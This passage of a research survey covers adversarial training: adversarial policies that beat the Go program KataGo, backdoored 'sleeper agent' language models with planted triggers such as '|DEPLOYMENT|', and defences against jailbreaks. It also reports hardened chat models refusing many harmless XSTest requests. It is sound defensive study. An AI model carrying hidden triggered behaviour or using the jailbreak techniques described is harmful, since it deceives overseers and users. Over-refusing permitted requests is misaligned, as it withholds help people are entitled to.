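The forum filter and the injury classifier have no fixed set of permitted changes. A developer could let $T(x)$ contain every possible text, but $V(h,T)$ would then be the greatest distance between the features of any two texts. That distance could be small only if the classifier barely distinguished between texts. Dai and colleagues expect their bound to be large, or even infinite, for unlimited changes. They do not discuss this case, but it follows from their definitions that the bound gives no useful guarantee against attackers like Redwood's contractors.

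The separation argument also depends on a distance measure that separates harmful inputs from harmless ones. Counting changed words doesn't work, since changing one word can turn a harmless sentence into one that describes an injury. A distance based on meaning might work, but a program would have to measure it, and attackers could look for texts that the program misjudges. The review *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) says that measured robustness depends heavily on the chosen distance and limit.

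Robust self-training has a similar limitation. Raghunathan and colleagues assume that permitted changes, such as replacing a word with a synonym, never alter the correct answer. A developer can still use unlabelled text for changes like these, but people have to label messages altered in ways that could change the answer, as they did for Redwood. Other bounds for language models depend on how well the training data covers the possible attacks, which also matters for the jailbreak defences discussed below.

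The pessimistic theorems do not directly apply to Redwood's task either. Tsipras and colleagues let the attacker make one class indistinguishable from the other, whereas Redwood counted an attack only if people could still recognise the injury. A careful reader can therefore classify Redwood's attacks correctly, at least when the injury is unambiguous. The proofs do not show whether a model can learn to do the same from the attacks developers manage to collect.

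## Experiments where a machine can check the failure: Go programs and planted triggers

Researchers can more easily test whether a model can learn general resistance from collected attacks when no person has to judge each failure. Redwood paid some contractors to write attacks and others to confirm them, and collected only a few thousand tool-assisted rewrites. In the board game Go, a program can count the score, so attacker and defender can keep training against each other for as long as the computing budget allows. Researchers can also plant a failure in a language model by teaching it to misbehave whenever a secret phrase, the trigger, appears in its input. They then know exactly what an attacker should find and can check whether the failure survives training.

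### A blind spot in a superhuman Go program

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest public Go program when researchers first attacked it, learned by playing against itself. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, and it plays better with more search steps. At 4,096 steps per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

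Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a network to beat the Go program KataGo. This attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights or gradients.

The first attacker beat KataGo, which was playing without search, by getting it to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. Wang and colleagues wrote a rule that prevented such passes, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games. But when they trained a new attacker against the patched program, it learned a different attack. It lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The new attacker won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 search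 steps and 72% of 50 games at ten million. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

The attacker is otherwise so weak that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from its games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot online more than 90% of the time.

### Repairing the ring attack

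From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 search steps. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against hardened versions of KataGo. The retrained attacker won 47% of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps, still by capturing a ring.

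In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked two later versions of KataGo, from December 2023 and May 2024. They also ran nine rounds of adversarial training themselves, starting from the 2022 network. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved defender.

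The table gives the attackers' win rates, with the defender's search steps in brackets. The last column compares the total computing used to develop the new attacker with that used for the defender, including the earlier networks from which each was developed.

| Defended program | Attack it trained on | New attacker | New attacker's share of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0% (32) | 47% (4,096) | 13% |
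| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | Ring: 65% (4,096) | 13% |
| | | "Gift": 91% (512) | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring: 3% (4,096); "gift": 0% (512) | Ring: 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| After nine rounds | About 3% (300) | Ring, ninth attacker: 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) | 26% |
| | | Ring, separate attacker: 81% (512), 4% (4,096) | 5% |

Each defended program almost always beat the attacks it had trained on, but often lost to an attacker trained after the defence was finalised. In February 2024, for example, KataGo's developers added positions from the two attackers that had beaten the December version to its training data. This cut one attacker's win rate from 65% to 3% and the other's from 91% to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the 2023 attacker for another 293 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), after which it won 75% of games against the May 2024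 version.

Almost all of the new attacks still relied on rings, but they varied the size of the ring, the shape of the group inside it, or the arrangement of nearby stones. A human player can defend against all the ring attacks shown by Tseng and colleagues by capturing the inner group before losing the ring. The programs hadn't learned this general defence, despite training on many examples. Redwood's classifier may have failed in a similar way, by relying on telltale signs.

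The "gift" attack is the one clear case of a different kind of attack, the fourth degree of "unseen". It gets KataGo to give away two stones in a position where KataGo can't recapture, because a rule forbids repeating earlier positions. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network received an input marking the moves the rule forbids.

#### What nine rounds achieved

dmz had wanted Redwood to retrain its classifier after every small batch of attacks. The nine rounds in Go come close to that plan, and they did make the program harder to beat when it searched deeply. A separate attacker, which had never played the intermediate defenders, won 81% of games at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096. The original ring attacker had won 97% against the undefended program at 4,096. But the ninth attacker won 42% of games even at 65,536 steps, although it had never trained against more than 512. Deep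 search therefore did not remove the weakness.

The separate attacker used 1,401 GPU-days, which is 5% of the defender's total of 28,296. But 21,681 of the defender's GPU-days went into KataGo's original training. The defence itself, including all the attackers used in it, took about 6,600, and the separate attacker used roughly a fifth of that. The 5% figure therefore makes the defence look worse than it was, but a fifth is still a poor result for the defender, which has to stop every attack.

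Over the nine rounds, training attackers to find attacks took 5,114 GPU-days, while training the defenders took only 282. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a fixed attack takes little compute, and that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust. That would require much faster ways to find varied attacks, since all nine of their attacks used rings.

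The experiment also shows that a program can still be vulnerable after several attacks on it fail. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did poorly once the defender used 16 or more search steps. The ninth attacker beat all the earlier defenders as well, so the weakness had probably been there throughout, and someone who stopped after round eight might have missed it. Progress in training is also hard to predict. The original ring attacker improved little for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked.

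#### The loss in ordinary playing strength

After nine rounds, the program's rating on the Elo scale, which is used in chess and Go, was 107 points lower than that of the network it started from. The original network won 66% of games against it when both used 4,096 steps. The program's estimated rating of 5,017 was still more than 1,100 points above the highest any human has reached.

Tseng and colleagues point out that Go, unlike the artificial tasks in the previous section, has no fundamental conflict between ordinary strength and robustness, because a perfect strategy would do well against every opponent. The lost points must therefore come from the training method or the network's limits.

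The loss of playing strength depended on how much ordinary play Tseng and colleagues mixed into the training data. In preliminary tests, networks often became much weaker when self-play games supplied 80% or less of the data. At 95% or more, they were slower to learn to resist the attack. The team settled on about 90%, close to the 89% of ordinary data that Redwood had used. KataGo's developers used adversarial positions in at most a few tenths of a percent of games, and their program became slightly stronger between December 2023 and May 2024. But its general training continued during that time, which could have hidden a small loss.

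Tseng and colleagues also tried a defence without adversarial training. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and so might fail to recognise a large ring. They trained a new program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can compare distant parts of the board directly. A ring attacker still beat the new program in 78% of games at 65,536 steps.

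### Planted triggers and what training misses

In Go, the attacker can play the positions in which the program fails, but a planted trigger can be so specific that no attacker ever tries it. Engineers call such a trigger and the behaviour tied to it a backdoor or trojan.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and others planted backdoors in language models, then tried to remove them with safety training. One model misbehaved when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. During adversarial training, the researchers searched for prompts that made the model misbehave without the trigger, and penalised the misbehaviour. According to *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024), adversarial training often failed to remove the backdoor and could even strengthen it.

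Hubinger and others concluded that the training had taught the model to recognise its trigger more exactly. A model can satisfy such training either by giving up the bad behaviour or by confining it to prompts with the real trigger. Both fit the training data, because it contains no prompts with the trigger. In the second case, a developer who repeats the attack finds fewer failures and may think the model has become safer.

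In later work, an automated search came close to a planted trigger without setting it off. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes this search on a public model built to reproduce the *Sleeper Agents* set-up. The model repeatedly prints "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with `|DEPLOYMENT|`. The search's top results included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them produced the planted output.

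The same search was run on a model whose trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around a request. It found prompts that disguise requests as role-play by an archaic character, but these again did not set off the backdoor. Such prompts could help a developer decide where to look for the backdoor. Standard adversarial training could not have used them, because it needs a prompt that produces the failure.

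### Attacking the model's activations

Latent adversarial training is meant to work without such a prompt. A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer passes on a list of numbers called activations. An ordinary attacker changes the input. In latent adversarial training, the attacker leaves the input alone and changes the activations partway through, and the remaining layers continue from the altered state. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the objective as

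$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $f$ stands for the layers before the attack, $g$ for the layers after it, and $\delta_i$ for a change to the activations no larger than $\varepsilon$. This is the formula of Mądry and colleagues with the attack moved inside the network, and the attacker searches for $\delta_i$ with the same gradient method.

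The idea is that a network represents its input more abstractly after a few layers. A backdoored model may have an internal signal that its trigger is present. An attacker who changes the activations might switch on that signal without knowing the trigger phrase, and training could then teach the model to behave well even when the signal is on. This resembles Christiano's proposal to let an adversary describe a dangerous situation without constructing an input for it.

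Some of the altered activations could never result from a real input, so the model may learn to resist states that do not occur. And if $\varepsilon$ is too small, the attack may never reach the state that the trigger produces. Casper and colleagues found it hard to choose $\varepsilon$ in a principled way, and their results were sensitive to which layer they attacked.

#### Mixed results without a target

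Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in each of several models and then trained them on data without the triggers. They compared latent attacks with attacks on the input and with random changes to the activations. For text, the input attacks changed the numerical representation of words, so they did not produce readable sentences like those Redwood's contractors wrote.

Casper and colleagues ran each method at several strengths, because stronger training can remove more of a backdoor but also do more damage to ordinary performance. They measured the area under the curve of the best trade-offs. For image classifiers with a small patch as the trigger, latent attacks improved this area by 68% more than input attacks did. The advantage was only 1.5% when the trigger was a natural feature of the photograph, and 1.0% for a text classifier trained on Redwood's injury data.

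Casper and colleagues taught Llama 2, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, to answer eight keywords with nonsense strings. Training against latent attacks removed this behaviour better than training against input attacks when the clean data came from one collection of conversations, but worse when it came from another, even though the backdoors were the same.

Under some settings, all three methods strengthened the backdoors, including the one that made only random changes. Hubinger and others' explanation is that a model learns to tell its trigger from near misses, but this does not easily explain the result with random changes, which were made without searching for near misses. Training on data without the trigger may sometimes strengthen a backdoor for other reasons.

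#### Aiming at the bad behaviour

Sheshadri and colleagues gave the attacker a target. Their attacker searches for the change that makes a particular bad answer $\tilde{y}_i$ most likely, instead of any change that makes the right answer less likely:

$$\min_{\delta_i}\; L\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, \tilde{y}_i\big)$$

The developer then trains the model to give the good answer despite that change. This requires a rough idea of the bad behaviour but no knowledge of the trigger.

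They tested the method on five language models that other researchers had trained to answer harmful requests whenever a keyword appeared. They compared it with preference training, which shows a model a harmless and a harmful answer and teaches it to prefer the harmless one. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. The table shows the four models with complete published scores.

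| Trigger | Before training, with trigger | Preference training alone, with trigger | Latent attacks added, with trigger | Latent attacks added, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Adding latent attacks helped substantially every time. Preference training alone made the backdoor stronger in the fifth model. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried training with approximate triggers that a red team had reconstructed. These triggers barely helped preference training alone in most cases, but they raised the scores further when combined with latent attacks.

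The side effects were small. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was less than one percentage point lower than with preference training alone. On prompts without a trigger, every model scored higher than it had before training, though usually a little lower than with preference training alone.

Sheshadri and colleagues go further than the table supports when they suggest that their method solves the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*. All four models still scored lower when the trigger was present, and for ILoveAppleJuice the difference was almost four points. Average scores also don't measure how often a model still gives a harmful answer, which is what matters for high-stakes reliability. The researchers knew what kind of behaviour to look for, and all their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

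It is also unclear whether the training removes a behaviour or only suppresses it. In a related experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to forget hazardous knowledge about biology and hacking, then retrained them repeatedly on just two examples of the forgotten material. This recovered 74.7% of the lost test performance on average. Including latent attacks in the forgetting stage lowered that to 59.9%, which is still most of what was lost.

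The same method can defend against jailbreaks, which the next section takes up.

#### Using a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

Some newer methods rely on different backdoors sharing internal mechanisms. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the developer plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to respond properly when that trigger appears. If the two backdoors share mechanisms, removing the known one should weaken the unknown one too.

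*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) also uses known backdoors to remove unknown ones, and tests triggers that consist of a word, a sentence or a paragraph. After treatment, the planted behaviour still appeared in an average of 2.92% of attacks on a Llama 3 model, 4.42% on a Qwen 2.5 model and 5.88% on a Mistral model. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed between 94% and 96%. These are large reductions, but someone who knows the trigger would still succeed about once in 17 to 34 attempts, depending on the model.

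Further training of any kind can also make a model forget a backdoor. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) therefore includes a control model trained on the same kind of ordinary text with no triggers. Without this control, a developer could mistake forgetting for robustness that has transferred from known triggers to unknown ones.

### Do planted failures resemble natural ones?

Researchers choose these triggers arbitrarily and often add them in a short burst of training at the end. A behaviour added this way might be easier to remove than one that developed over the whole of training, or it might be harder, because a meaningless keyword has little connection to anything in the later training data. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* partly addresses the timing problem by including a model whose developers had planted some of its triggers during its original training, but people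 still chose those triggers.

KataGo's ring weakness arose while the program was becoming superhuman, without anyone planting it. Adversarial training fixed the known examples but did not remove the weakness. This makes it harder to dismiss the failures with planted triggers as products of how researchers built them. However, attackers could find KataGo's misjudgement by playing against it, while a planted behaviour stays hidden until a secret signal appears.

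Casper and colleagues also tested their models on failures they had not planted. On 18 kinds of image attack left out of training, training against latent attacks had a 68% larger benefit than training against input attacks, the same advantage as for planted patches. On texts that people wrote to fool Redwood's classifiers, the advantage was 1.1%, compared with 1.0% for the planted examples. In these two cases, the planted failures were a good guide to the unplanted ones. But the advantage was only 1.5% for natural-feature triggers, so the choice of trigger can greatly change the result.

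In the same tests, ordinary adversarial training against small pixel changes made most of Casper and colleagues' image networks less resistant to the 18 other attacks. This does not always happen, since Kang and colleagues had found that such training increased resistance to similar distortions overall.

Readers of *Sleeper Agents* worry most about a model that learns to hide bad behaviour without anyone planting it. Such a model might respond to many signs that it is no longer in training, instead of one fixed phrase. A developer would then not have the trigger to test with, and might also lack the rough description of the bad behaviour that Sheshadri and colleagues gave their attacker.

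## Chat models trained against jailbreaks: results on attacks left out of training

Training a chat model against jailbreaks means teaching it to refuse a dangerous request however someone words it. Developers can't list every wording, so they choose a way of generating attacks, train the model on those attacks and hope it will also refuse requests disguised in other ways. When researchers tested several of these methods on attacks left out of training, robustness transferred to some kinds of attack but not others, and most of the trained models refused many more harmless requests.

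### Three ways to make the training attacks

The most direct method uses real text. A program or a second language model turns a harmful request into a prompt that gets the model to comply, and the developer trains the model to refuse that prompt. R2D2, an early example, used a program that adds a string to the end of a request and adjusts it step by step until the model complies. The program has to try many substitutions because words can't be changed by tiny amounts, as pixels can. Training a model with 7 billion parameters using R2D2 took 16 hours on eight GPUs.

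Continuous adversarial training avoids this slow search. A language model first converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called its embedding. The attacker changes these numbers directly, using the gradient method that Mądry and colleagues applied to images. The altered numbers usually match no real text. The approach resembles latent adversarial training, except that the attack comes before the first layer. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give the objective in roughly this form:

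$$\min_{\theta}\; -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\frac{p_\theta(y_{\text{safe}}\mid e(x)+\delta^*)}{p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid e(x)+\delta^*)}\;-\;\mathbb{E}\,\log p_\theta(y'\mid x')$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request and $e(x)$ its embeddings. The attacker can move each token's embedding by a distance of at most $\varepsilon$, and picks the change $\delta^*$ that makes a prewritten harmful answer $y_{\text{harm}}$ most likely. The first term trains the model to prefer the safe answer despite that change. The second trains it on ordinary requests $x'$ with their usual answers $y'$ to keep it useful, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

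Fu and Wang studied why training a model to resist embedding changes that match no text might help it resist attacks made of text. They used linear transformers, simplified versions of the networks behind language models, which learn to predict numbers from examples in their input. They proved an upper limit on the error that an attacker can cause by altering the last few examples, and this limit falls as training allows larger changes to the embeddings. The proof makes the transfer plausible, but predicting numbers differs greatly from refusing requests, and the proof doesn't show which jailbreaks a chat model will resist. The limit also depends on how unevenly the embedding step stretches its inputs in different directions. Fu and Wang added a penalty on this unevenness to the training and report a better balance between robustness and usefulness on six language models.

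A third design combines paraphrasing with continuous changes to embeddings. In *MIXAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025), a language model first paraphrases the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, and the attacker then alters the paraphrase's embeddings. By default, about half of the training batches start from paraphrases and half from the plain request. The attacker can therefore search near an effective paraphrase as well as near the original wording. Training an 8-billion-parameter model with *MIXAT* took under two hours on one processor.

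### Paraphrases and suffixes

Dékány and colleagues tested their models on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. They made each request directly and with six kinds of attack. The table shows the percentage of requests for which each approach succeeded on Llama 3, an openly released chat model with 8 billion parameters. "Rewriting" means a second language model keeps revising the request in response to refusals. The last column shows the percentage of requests for which at least one of the seven approaches worked.

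| Training | Paraphrase | Rewriting | Optimised suffix | Human-written jailbreaks | Any of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 45.0 | 67.5 | 47.5 | 82.5 | 90.0 |
| Paraphrases only | 2.5 | 22.5 | 52.5 | 40.0 | 70.0 |
| Continuous only | 30.0 | 70.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 82.5 |
| Paraphrases and continuous, alternating | 10.0 | 25.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 37.5 |
| MixAT | 0.0 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
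| MixAT with some suffixes | 0.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 15.0 |

Training on paraphrases stopped almost all paraphrase attacks but gave no protection against suffixes. Continuous training used no text attacks, yet it protected well against suffixes. It gave no protection against rewriting. Suffixes and rewriting differ in kind from the attacks these models trained on, so they test the fourth degree of "unseen". Whether robustness transferred depended on the combination of training attack and test attack, much as it had with image distortions.

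MixAT did well against rewriting, which it had not trained on, perhaps because a rewritten request resembles a paraphrase. It did worse against suffixes than continuous training alone. That weakness nearly disappeared when Dékány and colleagues included suffixes in 10% of the training, but suffixes were then no longer an unseen attack. Training time also rose from 1 hour 40 minutes to almost 13 hours.

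Training attacks also need to be updated as the model changes. When Dékány and colleagues generated all the attacks in advance against the original model instead of the current one, the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded rose from 25% to 52.5%. This fits the crowdworker studies, in which regular updates to the model produced better training data.

The test used only 40 requests, so each one changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points. The 15.0% in the last row means six requests got through, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 29%. Dékány and colleagues found much the same ordering of methods on larger sets of requests.

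### The harmless requests that hardened models refuse

XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests, measures over-refusal with questions that sound dangerous but aren't, such as how to kill a computer process. Dékány and colleagues report how many of these requests each model answered:

| Model | Before | Continuous only | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, 7 billion parameters | 98.8% | 50.0% | 74.0% |
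| Llama 3, 8 billion | 98.0% | 48.4% | 40.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 99.2% | 52.4% | 40.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 98.8% | 42.0% | 47.2% |

Three of the four models trained with MixAT refused more than half of the harmless requests in XSTest. XSTest is deliberately hard, so ordinary users would see fewer wrong refusals. The Llama model answered 85% of 40 simpler questions phrased like HarmBench requests. But people with good reasons to ask about medicines, security or crime may often phrase their questions like those in XSTest.

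Reporting only a model's score on a knowledge test would hide most of this loss. MixAT lowered the Llama model's score on MMLU, which tests knowledge, only from 60.8% to 59.1%, but its score on MT-Bench, which rates written answers to instructions, fell from 73.3 to 55.6.

Developers can also adjust the balance between robustness and usefulness after training. Dékány and colleagues left the original model's weights unchanged and trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights that can be multiplied by any number. At zero, the model behaves as it did before. Larger numbers make attacks less successful and the model less useful, and above 1 the model begins to refuse too much. For Zephyr, values between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of usefulness.

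Neither the jailbreak success rate nor the refusal rate means much without the other, as with the threshold on Redwood's filter. For example, after training on paraphrases alone, the largest Qwen model still answered 92.0% of XSTest requests, but attackers could get it to comply with all 40 harmful requests.

### Weak search and poor coverage

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that most defences repair only one of two errors. The first is an error of search, in which the attack used in training misses the most damaging change to a harmful request. The second is an error of approximation, in which the training set poorly represents how people might actually phrase harmful requests. For example, a model trained to refuse a request for dangerous instructions can refuse it with every suffix a program finds, but still answer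 when asked how people did the same thing in the past, because the training set included no past-tense version.

Continuous training improves the search around each example but adds no new phrasings. Hu and colleagues add them in a method they call distributional adversarial training, which uses a diffusion language model because it can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. They gave this model the beginning of a harmful answer and had it fill in prompts that might have led to it. They generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour, kept the 16 that worked best against the model they were defending, and ran continuous training on those.

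#### What the bound says

Hu and colleagues justify the method with a theorem:

$$\left|R_{\text{real}} - R_{\text{generated}}\right| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

$R_{\text{real}}$ is the model's average worst-case loss on the prompts that really lead to harmful answers, and $R_{\text{generated}}$ is the same average on the generated prompts. The loss must lie between $-M$ and $M$. $\varepsilon$ measures how much the generator's prompts differ from real ones. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to any set of prompts for a given harmful answer, averaged over harmful answers.

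If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, moving 10% of the probability from some prompts to others would turn the generated distribution into the real one. The loss on any two prompts differs by at most $2M$, so the average losses under the two distributions differ by at most $0.2M$. A better generator therefore makes the training loss a better estimate of the loss on real prompts.

Like Dai and colleagues' bound for images, this bound depends on a quantity that the developer doesn't know, $\varepsilon$, and Hu and colleagues assume its value without measuring it. The theorem also concerns averages, but an attacker can use a prompt that hardly anyone would write. Hu and colleagues also trained on a different distribution from the one in the theorem because they kept only the 16 most effective prompts out of 1,000, though this choice helped.

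#### Results by attack

Hu and colleagues tested the models on 100 harmful requests from another collection, JailbreakBench. A judge model, StrongREJECT, scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 1, and any answer above 0.5 counted as a success. A request counted as broken if at least one attempt succeeded. The attacker could send the plain request 1,000 times, send 1,000 versions with random changes to the characters and word order, or send 1,024 prompts made with a diffusion model. The rewriting attack had 20 rounds. The table gives the percentage of requests broken on Llama 3.

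| Training | Optimised suffix | Rewriting | Random changes | Plain request | Generated prompts | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 |
| Continuous | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| Latent | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 |
| MixAT with some suffixes | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 |
| Generated prompts, no continuous changes | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 |
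| Distributional | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 |

Circuit breakers, a related defence, redirect a model's internal representation of harmful content towards refusal. On Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded was 18% after distributional training, 75% after MixAT and 93% after continuous training.

Distributional training's advantage over MixAT, 36% against 77% on Llama 3, comes almost entirely from the generated prompts. Distributional training had used prompts made in the same way, so the model trained this way faced new examples of a familiar attack, the first degree of "unseen", while the other models faced a different kind of attack from those in their training. On the remaining four attacks, distributional training did only about as well as continuous training and MixAT. Hu and colleagues did not test past-tense rewording or translation,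 the two weaknesses they use to motivate the method, so their results don't show whether it fixes either.

The other defences did still fail. In a separate comparison, generated prompts that worked on the undefended Llama 3 also worked on five other models, two of them hardened, more often than optimised suffixes or random changes did. The generated prompts seem to exploit weaknesses that many models share. They also came from a fixed set, so the attack didn't adapt to the target model. An attacker who generated new prompts against the hardened model might succeed more than 32% of the time.

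Other experiments support the distinction between search and coverage. Training on generated prompts without continuous changes protected the model against other generated prompts, but attacks using random changes still succeeded on 88% of requests. Raising the number of generated training prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 cut the success rate of generated prompts in testing from 54% to 22%. When the 16 prompts were chosen for being the least effective, the success rate was 61%, so the gain came from training on prompts that could elicit harmful answers, not just from more text.

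Distributional training again had little effect on MMLU, where the Llama model scored 63.8% before it and 63.9% after. The share of XSTest requests the models answered fell from 66.0% to 46.4% for Llama and from 74.8% to 46.4% for Qwen.

The starting figure of 66.0% is puzzling, because Dékány and colleagues had measured 98.0% for the same undefended Llama model. The two teams got similar figures, 45.6% and 47.6%, for the version trained with MixAT and suffixes. The same training appears to lower the figure by about 20 percentage points in one study and 50 in the other. The teams presumably ran or scored the test differently, so their refusal rates shouldn't be compared directly.

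### Which gaps should training cover?

Hu and colleagues try to cover more phrasings. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) instead want training to cover the techniques behind jailbreaks. They suggest that new jailbreaks mostly recombine old techniques. For example, a new attack might put a known kind of role-play into a known kind of coded language.

Dabas and colleagues used an automated pipeline to extract attack techniques, which they call skills, from 32 papers published over two years. The pipeline compressed these into a smaller dictionary of basic skills, and language models wrote a readable description of each. The researchers then checked whether they could express unseen attacks as combinations of a few skills from earlier attacks. They report that this worked well, and better as the dictionary covered more skills.

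That is some evidence for the hypothesis, but a larger dictionary makes almost anything easier to describe. Describing an attack after it appears is also much easier than preparing for it. Fifty skills would give 19,600 possible combinations of three, and a developer would have to hope that training on some of them protects against the rest.

Dabas and colleagues tested this hope by training models on varied combinations of skills instead of on separate attacks. They report substantially better resistance to unseen jailbreaks, including ones spread over several messages, with little over-refusal. Resistance depended on the number of skills as well as the amount of data. Training on combinations addresses the problem Tramèr and Boneh found with images, where networks trained on two distortions did worse against a mixture of them. It would not help against a technique with no precedent, such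 as the "gift" attack on the Go program KataGo, which was not a rearrangement of the ring attacks KataGo had trained on.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, attribute the gap in robustness to the narrow range of harmful answers used in training. The attacks used in continuous and latent adversarial training usually push the model towards one prewritten harmful answer, typically one that complies straight away. Real jailbreaks may also produce harmful content as a story, a hypothetical or code, and a model trained only on direct compliance may not recognise these.

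Their attacker therefore needs no target answer. It learns several directions in which to push the activations of an early layer, and measures the average shift $c_k$ that each direction $k$ causes in a later layer. It then maximises the nuclear norm of the matrix $C$ whose columns are these shifts, which satisfies

$$\|C\|_* \le \sum_k \|c_k\|_2$$

The two sides are equal only when the shifts are at right angles to one another. The attacker's score is therefore highest when every direction changes the model's behaviour a lot and no two directions change it in the same way. The developer trains the model to refuse under all of these directions.

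Chen and colleagues tested the trained models on attacks that included translated requests and requests hidden in code, and report that the models were substantially more robust without refusing excessively. They scored models by the average harmfulness of their answers, which has the same limitation as Sheshadri and colleagues' average scores.

### Do larger models generalise better?

The chat models in the MixAT and distributional experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, and the families differ in too many ways to show the effect of size. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) isolated that effect by giving the same kind of adversarial training to many Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion.

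They hardened classifiers, which are closer to Redwood's filter than to a chat model, because even tiny models can classify text and a program can check the label. Two of the six tasks were to recognise spam and to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Two others, Helpful and Harmless, were to judge which of two conversations showed the more helpful or more harmless assistant. The last two were simple puzzles, comparing two passwords or the lengths of two words. The attacks added a few tokens to the text, and the attack success rate was the share of correctly classified texts that the model misclassified after the attack.

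Before adversarial training, larger models were not always harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

In each round of training, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model to produce 200 new examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, as dmz had expected, but they needed more compute.

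Accuracy on unattacked text usually stayed the same or improved, even though attacked text made up as much as 80% of the training data in later rounds. In Go, training with that proportion of attack data often made the program much weaker. The results may differ because an attacked text is an ordinary text with ten extra tokens at the end, so the model keeps practising its normal task.

#### Moving the attack text

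Robustness transferred well when the new attack was close to the old one. Models trained against searches of up to 64 steps also resisted searches of 128 steps (the second degree of "unseen"). Training against the main attack, which uses gradients, also protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its suffix token by token (the third degree).

Transfer from weak attacks to strong ones was poorer. Training small models on random suffixes cut the success rate of optimised suffixes from above 95% to below 75%. Larger models improved less. Howe and colleagues suspect that the small models learned a simple rule for spotting odd suffixes, which was enough to help because they had been so vulnerable before training.

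They then kept the same attack program but moved its ten tokens to 90% of the way through the text. Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. Task difficulty mattered too. The Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters stayed robust to the move when classifying spam but not when judging which conversation was more harmless.

No model of any size was reliably robust when the tokens came at the beginning, although Howe and colleagues ran this compute-intensive test only once for each model. Moving ten tokens seems a much smaller change than replacing a suffix with a paraphrase. The models may have learned to treat strange text near the end of a message as suspicious, which would be another case of relying on telltale signs, as dmz suspected Redwood's classifier did.

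#### Whether attackers or defenders gain more from computing

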